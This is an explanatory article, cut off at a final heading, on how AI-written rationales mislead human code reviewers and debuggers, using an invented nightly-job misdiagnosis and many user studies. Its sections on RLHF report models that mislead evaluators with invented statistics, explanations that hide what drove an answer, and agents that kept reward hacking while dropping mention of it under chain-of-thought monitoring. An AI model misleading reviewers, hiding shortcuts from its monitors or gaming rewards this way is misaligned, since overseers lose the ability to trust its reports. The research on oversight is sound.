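# How plausible rationales mislead human overseers during debugging and review

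## What reviewers are shown and how it can mislead them

AI systems built on large language models now write code, answer questions about documents and diagnose faults in running software. In many workplaces, a human reviewer still has to approve the work before anyone uses it, and can also reject or correct it. The system usually supplies a rationale, which is a set of reasons that may or may not describe what led it to its output. A rationale can shorten the review and point to the right place to look, but it can also persuade the reviewer to approve something wrong or to search for a fault in the wrong part of the program.

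In software, the check is usually code review. Google defines this as review of code by someone other than its author, often before the code enters the codebase, and its engineers review essentially every change. Reviewers receive a change as a pull request, which contains a prose description and a diff, the list of added and removed lines. They look for defects, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team.

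Debugging starts with a failure. Someone looks for the fault that produced it, changes something, and checks whether the failure is gone. When an AI agent does the debugging and a person reviews the fix, the reviewer has to judge both the change to the code and the agent's claim about what caused the failure.

### What arrives for review

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Software carries out the model's actions and returns the results to it until the task counts as complete (*Testing with Coding Agents*, 2026). GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) describes the usual workflow, in which the agent works in the background, then requests a review and leaves session logs of what it did.

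The agent that writes the code also writes the description, and the style varies by product. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex tends to use headers and lists, GitHub Copilot uses many code blocks, and Cursor writes polite, plain prose. These styles affect how easy a description is to read, but not whether the code is correct.

Besides the description, there is a longer record of the agent's work. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides this record into the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the output of those tools. The messages contain plans, assumptions and claims to have finished, while the tool output records what happened when something ran. In one case, an agent extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects, wrote that its new code would still respect any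 conversion function a developer had registered. A reviewing agent tested this by registering a function that always returns 999 and running both the old and new code. The old code returned 999, but the new code returned 1, the value in the input. The first agent's message suggested what to check, and running the check exposed the defect. All the reviewers in the study were AI agents, so it doesn't show how people would use the same record.

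Many models also reason in text before they answer, but reviewers rarely see that text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for this feature of its Claude models, developers get at most a summary written by a different model, and most newer models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request. A pull request may also contain tests, perhaps written by the same agent that wrote the code, and comments from another AI system. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) names CodeRabbit and Sourcery among the tools that comment on individual lines and post review decisions. The word "explanation" covers anything shown to make an output understandable, including rationales, highlighted evidence and reasoning summaries.

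How much of this people read is hard to measure. Agarwal and colleagues found that in the public GitHub projects they followed, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the rate for human-written ones. They warn that such trends can reverse under equally defensible analytical choices, such as whether to count the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer.

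### A job that fails at half past midnight

In an invented example, a company in London runs a job at 00:30 local time every night to build a report on the previous day. The job worked all winter but has failed every night since the clocks went forward in March, and its log shows a database timeout. An AI agent investigates and opens a pull request. It writes in the description that new nightly backups load the database so heavily that the job's queries time out, so it has made the job retry for up to an hour. A reviewer approves the change. That night the job fails at first, keeps retrying, and then succeeds.

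The job times out in summer because it starts before the closing record it needs has been written, not because of the backups. Another program writes that record to the database at midnight UTC, the international time standard, which ignores summer time. In winter, London runs on UTC, so the record is half an hour old when the job starts. In summer, midnight UTC is 01:00 in London, so the job starts thirty minutes before the record exists, waits, and logs a timeout. With an hour of retries, the job is still running at 01:00, so it finds the record and finishes.

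Calling the reviewer careless would be unfair, because the backups are new, heavy load does cause timeouts, and retrying is a sensible response to temporary load. The fix also appears to work, but its success fits both explanations of the fault equally well. Running the job on a night without backups would have shown which was right. If someone later moves the backups to another hour and deletes the retries as no longer needed, the job will fail again. If the clocks go back in October before then, the fault will disappear and the most recent change will get the credit.

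Agarwal and colleagues developed a theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. Practitioners report that polished, idiomatic code makes reviewers less vigilant, and complain that agent-written code has no human author who could explain why it was written that way. A rationale supplies that explanation, whether or not it is accurate. These reports are opinions, some from companies with tools to sell, and the paper presents its theory as a set of claims for others to test.

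### Four outcomes, and why accuracy hides two of them

Reviewers can err by accepting wrong work, which is a false acceptance, or by rejecting correct work, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* items that reviewers accept, so it does not shrink merely because most of the work is good.

Overall accuracy does not have that property. In an invented example, an AI system submits 100 changes, 80 right and 20 wrong. Two equally able groups of reviewers judge them, one with rationales and one without.

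| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right work accepted (of 80) | 60 | 70 |
| Right work rejected (of 80) | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong work rejected (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong work accepted (of 20) | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 25% | 12.5% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |

With rationales, reviewers approve ten more pieces of correct work and only four more pieces of incorrect work, so their accuracy rises six points to 80%. But they now approve half of the incorrect work, up from less than a third, and they would also score 80% by approving everything without reading it.

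Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, that when a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer scores 90%. Their measure therefore gives right and wrong answers equal weight. It also separates the cases a rater would have judged correctly without a justification from those the rater would have got wrong. Weighting right and wrong work equally turns the gain in the table into a small loss, from 72.5% to about 69%. The reviewers with rationales were readier to accept both right and wrong work (a shift in response bias) but no better at telling the two apart (their sensitivity). When Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 83.6% from the answer alone and 80.9% with the model's justification. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the gap and the group are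 both small.

Whether the rationales in the table help overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a false rejection does 1 unit of harm and a false acceptance does *c* units. The total harm is 20 + 6*c* without rationales and 10 + 10*c* with them, so rationales reduce it when *c* is below 2.5. That may well be true for wording on a help page, but it probably isn't for code that moves money.

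One also has to decide whether "right" refers to the patch or the diagnosis before counting anything. The patch to the London job is an acceptable stopgap because the report is ready by morning, but the diagnosis is wrong. A reviewer who approves the pull request because the description makes sense has falsely accepted the diagnosis, and a tally based on whether the job ran would count that as a success.

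### Trust, agreement and reliance

Many studies of explanations measure trust, agreement or reliance, which are easier to measure than these four outcomes. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people how they feel about a system. Agreement means that the person's decision matches the system's. Reliance means acting on the system's advice, and over-reliance means following that advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behavior, regardless of how people feel.

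An engineer who already suspected the backups will agree with the agent without having relied on it, so agreement is easy to mistake for reliance. Such agreement has its own danger; *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right, so a switch could be a correction or a new mistake. A full account of each decision must include whether the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. When a person gives a wrong final answer after wrong advice, the advice did harm if their first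 answer was right, but may have changed nothing if it was already wrong. The simplest way of scoring counts both cases as over-reliance. Automation bias, the use of automated advice in place of one's own search for evidence, could explain either case. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so the numbers may not apply to professional reviewers.

How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it, in either direction. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated human experts above AI systems but still turned to the AI, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may also rely on AI to save time and effort, whether or not they trust it.

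An older experiment shows that the explanations people trust more can leave them worse at catching errors, which a study measuring only trust would miss. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given level. A simulated AI gave advice, and some participants also saw explanations, either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or photographs of plates it considered similar. Explanations raised trust, and they raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and most preferred that version, but when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% with the photographs. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found on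 three other datasets that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, with 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved passages, and a third had an explanation by a language model. The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, against 71.5% for the article group, and reported more trust in the AI. Overall accuracy was 80.8% for the explanation group and 85.7% for the article group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together, the acceptance and accuracy figures imply that the explanation group accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers and the article group about 26%, a gap that the accuracy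 figures alone would largely hide.

The size of that effect is limited evidence about code review, because the explanation group could not open the article and so had nothing to check the explanation against. They had also been told that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. It was reasonable for participants to defer to it under those conditions. A reviewer who has the diff on the same screen as the rationale is better able to check the rationale, at least if they read the diff.

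### Where the fault lies, and whose it is

Error attribution can mean two different things. In the first sense, it means identifying which line, component or input produced a failure. In the London case, the fault is in the schedule, which follows local time while the closing record follows UTC, but the agent blames an overloaded database. Faults can also be misplaced within a model. In one of the food examples from Buçinca and colleagues, the simulated AI gave wrong advice about churros with chocolate because it had mistaken them for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The fault lay in recognising the food, so someone who blamed the system's knowledge of fat would have tried to repair the wrong part.

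In the second sense, error attribution concerns responsibility. Those who might be responsible for a bad merge include the agent, the developer who gave it the task and the reviewer who approved the result. Some rules assign responsibility in advance. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count towards the required number, so somebody else must approve it. Irons and colleagues describe policies that make users answerable for the accuracy of generated answers. These policies were adopted after lawyers got into trouble over their use of AI tools. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample believe that review improves when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, but nobody in the study measured this.

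A mistake about where a fault lies easily becomes a mistake about who is responsible for it. If the team wrongly concludes that the backups broke the report, it will blame the people who run the database, and they will spend a week rearranging backups that were doing no harm. Knowing who is responsible for the misdiagnosis doesn't locate the fault. The team may agree that the agent was wrong and that the reviewer should have caught it, but the job will still start half an hour too early every night until October.

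## Judging what a stated reason is evidence of

The reviewer of the London job approved the pull request because its description made sense. The weight the reviewer should have given this depends on how often the agent's descriptions make sense even when its diagnosis is wrong. The reviewer can't learn that by rereading the description.

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the exact relation. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that the work is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

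odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right work with sound-looking reasons ÷ share of wrong work with sound-looking reasons)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio, and the rationale changes the odds only through it. Suppose 80% of an agent's work is right, so the odds start at 4. If reasons look sound for 90% of the right work and 80% of the wrong work, the ratio is 1.125 and the odds rise to 4.5, or a probability of about 82%. A reviewer who assumes that reasons look sound for only 10% of the wrong work will use a ratio of 9, get odds of 36, and feel about 97% sure that the work is right.

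In a batch of 100 changes, 72 right ones and 16 wrong ones would come with reasons that look sound. The confident reviewer expects one in 37 of these 88 changes to be wrong, but the true figure is two in 11. The mistake is easy to make because experience with good work shows how often right changes come with sound-looking reasons, but not how often wrong ones do. Reasons that look bad are more informative here. They accompany 10% of right changes and 20% of wrong ones, so they halve the odds that a change is right and lower confidence from 80% to 67%.

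Both rates depend on who is reading and what they already know. A reader who knew that the closing record follows UTC would have found the backup explanation weak. A description that only restates what the reviewer has already seen in the diff adds nothing, however well it reads.

### Why wrong work comes with good reasons

Some rationales are post-hoc explanations, written after the answer to justify it. A language model generates text piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text before it. Once that text contains "Answer B is right", the model is likely to continue with an argument for B, whether or not B is right.

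A stated reason may also omit what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what led the system to its output. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Its researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Those models are old now, but newer measurements, including Google's from October 2026 below, show that omission is still a problem.

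Faithfulness is separate from truth. The agent in the London case may have blamed the backups for exactly the reasons it gave, but it was still wrong. A valid proof, in turn, is valid no matter how the model found it. Unfaithful reasons do the most damage when the reviewer can't check the argument and has to rely on the model's account of how it did the work.

Training is a third problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Raters can only reward what looks right to them in the time they have.

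Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes an unwanted trait more common. They study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but their central theorem covers any unwanted trait. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The odds of the trait are therefore multiplied by the average weight of responses with it divided by the average weight of those without it, just as Bayes' rule multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and agreeing responses have three times the weight of the others. The odds of agreement rise from 1 in 4 to 3 in 4, which means the model agrees 43% of the time. A model that began at 2% would reach only about 6%, so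 a model that is sure of the facts, and therefore rarely agrees, changes much less. In their experiments, the reward often favoured agreement, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

If the person who filed the London ticket had added "probably the new backups", an agent's report that the backups were the cause would deserve less weight.

### Wen's experiment and the dispute over it

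*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong work more convincing to people. The study compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, recruited through the freelance site Upwork, saw the passage, the question and the argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, though reading the whole passage would normally take about 15 minutes. The researchers trained one version of the model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a general reward learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models.

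For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged solutions to algorithmic problems. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. That reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

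The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. No evaluator saw a question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
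| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The evaluators hadn't put in less effort either, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

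Before training, the model might start an argument for a wrong answer by defending A and end up defending B, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more coherent and its invented evidence was more believable; one evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. The students who evaluated the programs saw no written argument, so only the question-answering half bears directly on rationales, but the programming half shows that code can become misleading in the same way.

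Later work has not replicated the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the effect may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the three settings and found no evidence there for the original claim, but they did not repeat the other two. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they add that they don't dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

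The dispute is over the training. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, which is still a useful measure of how far better-made arguments can mislead people who are short of time. But the experiment no longer strongly supports the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models, and its percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for today's coding agents.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

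Google found a related effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

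Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to its products.

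The model's written reasoning became weaker evidence over the run, though someone who judged the run by it would have thought the problem was going away. If honest work never mentions a hack, silence about shortcuts was about nine times as likely from honest work as from a hack at the start (1 ÷ 0.112), and less than three times as likely by the end (1 ÷ 0.364). A reviewer who began 80% confident that the work was honest, and found nothing suspicious in the reasoning, could have justified about 97% confidence before the training and about 92% after it.

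Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had earlier applied such pressure deliberately, by adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the training reward. Gentle pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but under strong pressure the agents kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

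### Measuring whether reasons expose errors

The measure that Zhu and colleagues propose, error verifiability, gives right and wrong answers equal weight by averaging a rater's accuracy over four groups:

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

- v₁: right answers that the rater would have accepted anyway
- v₂: right answers that the rater would have rejected
- v₃: wrong answers that the rater would have rejected anyway
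- v₄: wrong answers that the rater would have accepted

Each term is the share of verdicts in that group that are correct after the rater has read the justification. A rater who accepts everything scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing. The last group matters most for false acceptance because the justification has to reveal an error that the rater would otherwise have missed.

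Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as raters on five sets of mathematical and factual questions, because collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much. The models' agreement with the students in the human study was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call that high, but "moderate" would be fairer. The students also judged only mathematics, so the figure doesn't cover the factual questions.

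Training that made models more accurate did little to improve verifiability. One open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, gained 56 percentage points of accuracy on grade-school word problems between its raw and finished versions. Its verifiability peaked after it was trained to imitate good examples, then fell after the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers. Among wrong answers that a rater would have accepted, the share caught with the justification dropped from about 72% to 60% between those stages. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training polishes every answer and removes the cues that used to reveal errors.

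They also compared seven models of different sizes, and the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. Selection may explain part of this, because a strong model's remaining mistakes are probably subtle, and sorting answers into two difficulty levels can't fully correct for that. Either way, as an agent improves, its remaining errors become harder for a reviewer to see in its reasons.

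Two methods raised the score, and both added information from outside the original justification. For mathematics, the system compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to show inconsistencies. For factual questions, it added the results of an external fact-check. Rewriting justifications in another style didn't consistently help, and neither did wording them to match how likely the answer was to be right. A team reviewing code might therefore learn more from a second independent attempt or a test's output than from asking the agent to explain itself more clearly, though this is an extrapolation because the study included no code.

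### When reasons do help

Rationales can still be useful. The evaluators who caught Wen's untrained model defending A and then B did so by reading its reasons. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, language-model raters that couldn't reason before answering were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answer and 85% when they also saw the justification. Raters that could reason first reached 85% without the justification, so the justification had saved the others the work of solving the problem. The students could mostly solve the problems themselves and gained nothing from the justifications. User studies that show explanations to some people and withhold them from others are a better guide to what human reviewers gain.

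The evidence is more favourable for reasoning that a model writes while it works. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to read o3-mini's reasoning as it wrote code. This could catch reward hacking far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, because an agent planning to cheat on a test often wrote the plan down. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) suggests this will last a while, since the models it covers had little ability to shape their reasoning on request and so would find it hard to keep a plan out of it. But Cheng points out that Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

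Unlike raw reasoning, a pull request description is written for reviewers to read after the work is done, so evidence that the reasoning reveals cheating is only weak evidence that the description will.

A description can make claims that the reviewer can test. For example, the reviewer could run the original London job on a night without backups. Success would be far more likely under the agent's diagnosis than under the true one, so the result would have a likelihood ratio well away from 1, unlike the agent's prose. The agent's explanation was wrong, but because it named the backups, it gave the reviewer enough to think of the experiment that would have refuted it.

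## Deciding whether reviewers should see an explanation

A team that uses a coding agent can show reviewers the change with the agent's rationale, the change alone, or the change with links to logs and documents. To choose well, the team needs to know separately how an explanation affects reviewers when the work is right and when it is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues studied this question using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, because when an AI is far better than its users, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their scores. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) summarize what such experiments had found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People performed no better with explanations than with the recommendation alone, and even explanations written by people increased reliance on wrong recommendations as well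 as right ones. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it.

### An experiment with 257 medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, paid 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school to work through 15 cases each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In each case the students chose which of five drugs to prescribe, though the paper calls these decisions diagnoses. The AI advice came from GPT-4o, which picked the right drug for 73.4% of the questions in the question bank. The students averaged 61.7% on a short test beforehand.

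For each case, a student divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the AI's advice, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw an explanation. Each division earned the student 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared differences between the student's figures and the correct ones, which were 1 for the right drug and 0 for the others. A student who put 70% on the right drug and 30% on a wrong one earned 1.82 yuan, and a student who reversed those figures earned 1.02. Under this rule, people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. "Accuracy" in the results means the percentage a student put on the right drug.

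Explanations made the students more willing to follow the AI's advice, but hardly any better at judging when to follow it. When the advice was right, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, from 14.3% to 9.4%. The advice was right in 73% of cases, so the average gain was 3.3 points. With right and wrong advice weighted equally, accuracy rose only from 50.9% to 51.6%.

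Most of the damage from wrong advice came from the advice itself, so hiding the explanation would have prevented only the smaller part of it. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, students who started with the right drug put about 80% on it before they got wrong advice. That fell to 36% when the advice came alone and to 21% when it came with an explanation.

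Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an explanation is equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. Such an explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave people exactly as confident as the bare advice did. The students' beliefs shifted further than that. The researchers calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify shifts of that size under Bayes' rule. With explanations, the implied accuracy was 88.2% for right advice and 79.2% for wrong advice, both above the true 73%. Without explanations, it was already 83.9% and 75.8%, so the students overreacted to the bare advice and explanations made them overreact more.

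Half of the students saw the AI's top two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Seeing this uncertainty did not protect them from bad explanations. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered their scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw one recommendation. The researchers conclude that combining percentages with explanations backfires, but their figures support a milder reading, that explanations removed much of the benefit of showing percentages, but not all of it. With wrong advice and an explanation, students who saw percentages scored 11.6%, while those who saw one recommendation scored 7.3%.

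### How often the AI must be right

Whether this trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is right and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. An explanation adds *g* points of accuracy when it is right and removes *l* points when it is wrong, and each lost point does *c* times as much harm as a gained point does good. Explanations then pay on average when

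*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *l*

or, rearranged, when *p* is above *cl* ÷ (*g* + *cl*). The students' results give these thresholds:

| | Effect when AI is right | Effect when AI is wrong | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, lost point costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% | 94% |
| Saw one recommendation | +6.6 | −3.1 | 32% | 90% |
| Saw two options with percentages | +6.0 | −6.6 | 52% | 96% |
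| First answer was right | +0.6 | −14.4 | 96% | 99.8% |
| First answer was wrong | +13.9 | −1.3 | 9% | 65% |

For wording on a help page, where a lost point does about as much harm as a gained point does good, almost any usable AI is accurate enough to justify showing its explanations, but for code that moves money, an AI that is right 90% of the time is not. If the AI is right 80% of the time, showing explanations is worthwhile as long as a lost point does less than about five times as much harm as a gained point does good.

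The last two rows matter more than the average. For students who already had the right drug, an explanation did almost nothing when the AI agreed with them, but it lowered their score by 14.4 points when the AI was wrong. Students who started with a wrong drug gained 13.9 points from explanations of right advice, and explanations of wrong advice could do them little further harm. Because the loss and the gain are nearly equal, showing an explanation when a reviewer and the AI disagree helps on balance if the AI is usually right in those cases, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A team might reasonably want to show rationales to a new hire and be much less sure about showing them to the engineer who wrote the scheduler.

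These thresholds are rough. The ends of the paper's 95% confidence intervals give a range of 19% to 62% for the 44% threshold and 83% to 97% for the 94% threshold. The abstract of the earlier draft also gives the effects as 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would put the thresholds at 52% and 96%, although that draft's main table has the same 6.3 and 4.9 as the later version.

A bigger problem is that *g* and *l* probably change as the AI improves. People accept more of a better system's answers with or without reasons, so an explanation has less room to increase acceptance. Zhu and colleagues also found that a better system's remaining mistakes tend to be harder to see in its justifications. A team whose agent is right 94% of the time can use the formula, but it should measure its own *g* and *l* rather than use values measured in medical students.

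How much a reviewer knows seems to matter, though the evidence is less clear. In an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues divided students by skill and confidence. With explanations, skilled but unsure students gained 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, a slight net loss at the AI's actual accuracy. Unskilled but confident students had a net gain of 9.9 points. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a more reassuring result for experts in a study of skin diagnosis. Explanations by a language model helped lay users when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, but experienced primary care physicians benefited either way.

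The results may be compatible. A student in the better half of a class can know the right drug without knowing why the AI's argument for another one fails, while a physician with years of practice is more likely to know both. Novices may fare worst. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones brought no significant gain.

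### Text, pictures and sources

The explanations discussed so far have been paragraphs of prose. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared prose with saliency maps, images that highlight the regions that most influenced a model. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI's suggestion, which came alone for 20, with a map for 20, with text for 20 and with both for 20. The suggestion was right 70% of the time.

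Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with maps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and map together. Yet they liked text best and maps least, and they judged the model with maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same image classifier.

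Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, regardless of whether the suggestion was correct. A wrong suggestion can come with a mostly correct explanation, such as one that accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Participants who saw such an explanation were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than if they had seen no explanation. The accurate remarks about the backups in the London pull request can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

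Explanations did help when right suggestions came with sound explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations. In those cases, text and map together beat no explanation by 6.3 points, while text alone did no better than no explanation. A plausible reason is that the map shows readers where to look for what the text describes, so a false description is easier to catch.

Pictures don't always solve the problem, though. In a trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and reported by the University of Michigan in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of diagnostic models that had learned from biased medical data. The explanations helped clinicians spot the models' bad advice less than regulators hope. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates.

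Links to sources have a better record. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

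Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's work. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, even compared with no explanation. The evidence for this last result is weaker because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Those contradictions arose naturally instead of being planted, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Both sources and explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is harmful if the follow-up would have exposed the mistake.

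### Right advice with wrong reasons

All of these break-even calculations count a case as a success if the AI's answer is right, even if its explanation is wrong. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, studied correct answers paired with incorrect explanations. They asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI's advice was always correct. One group got no advice, one got only the advice, one got the advice with a correct explanation, and one got it with an explanation that cited features of another style. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help.

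| | Accuracy with the AI | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Wrong explanations did little harm to the immediate decision. The gap between 86.0% and 87.9% is well within chance, but the gap to 92.5% is not. The later test results are in the same direction, but the difference there between correct and wrong explanations is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.085).

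The researchers also asked people to describe each style in their own words and had a language model grade the answers. People who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the advice. This is the most worrying result for debugging, because a reviewer who approves a good patch with a bad diagnosis goes on believing the diagnosis. When the next job fails in the London case, the reviewer will still believe that backups cause timeouts.

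### Where explanations did reduce over-reliance

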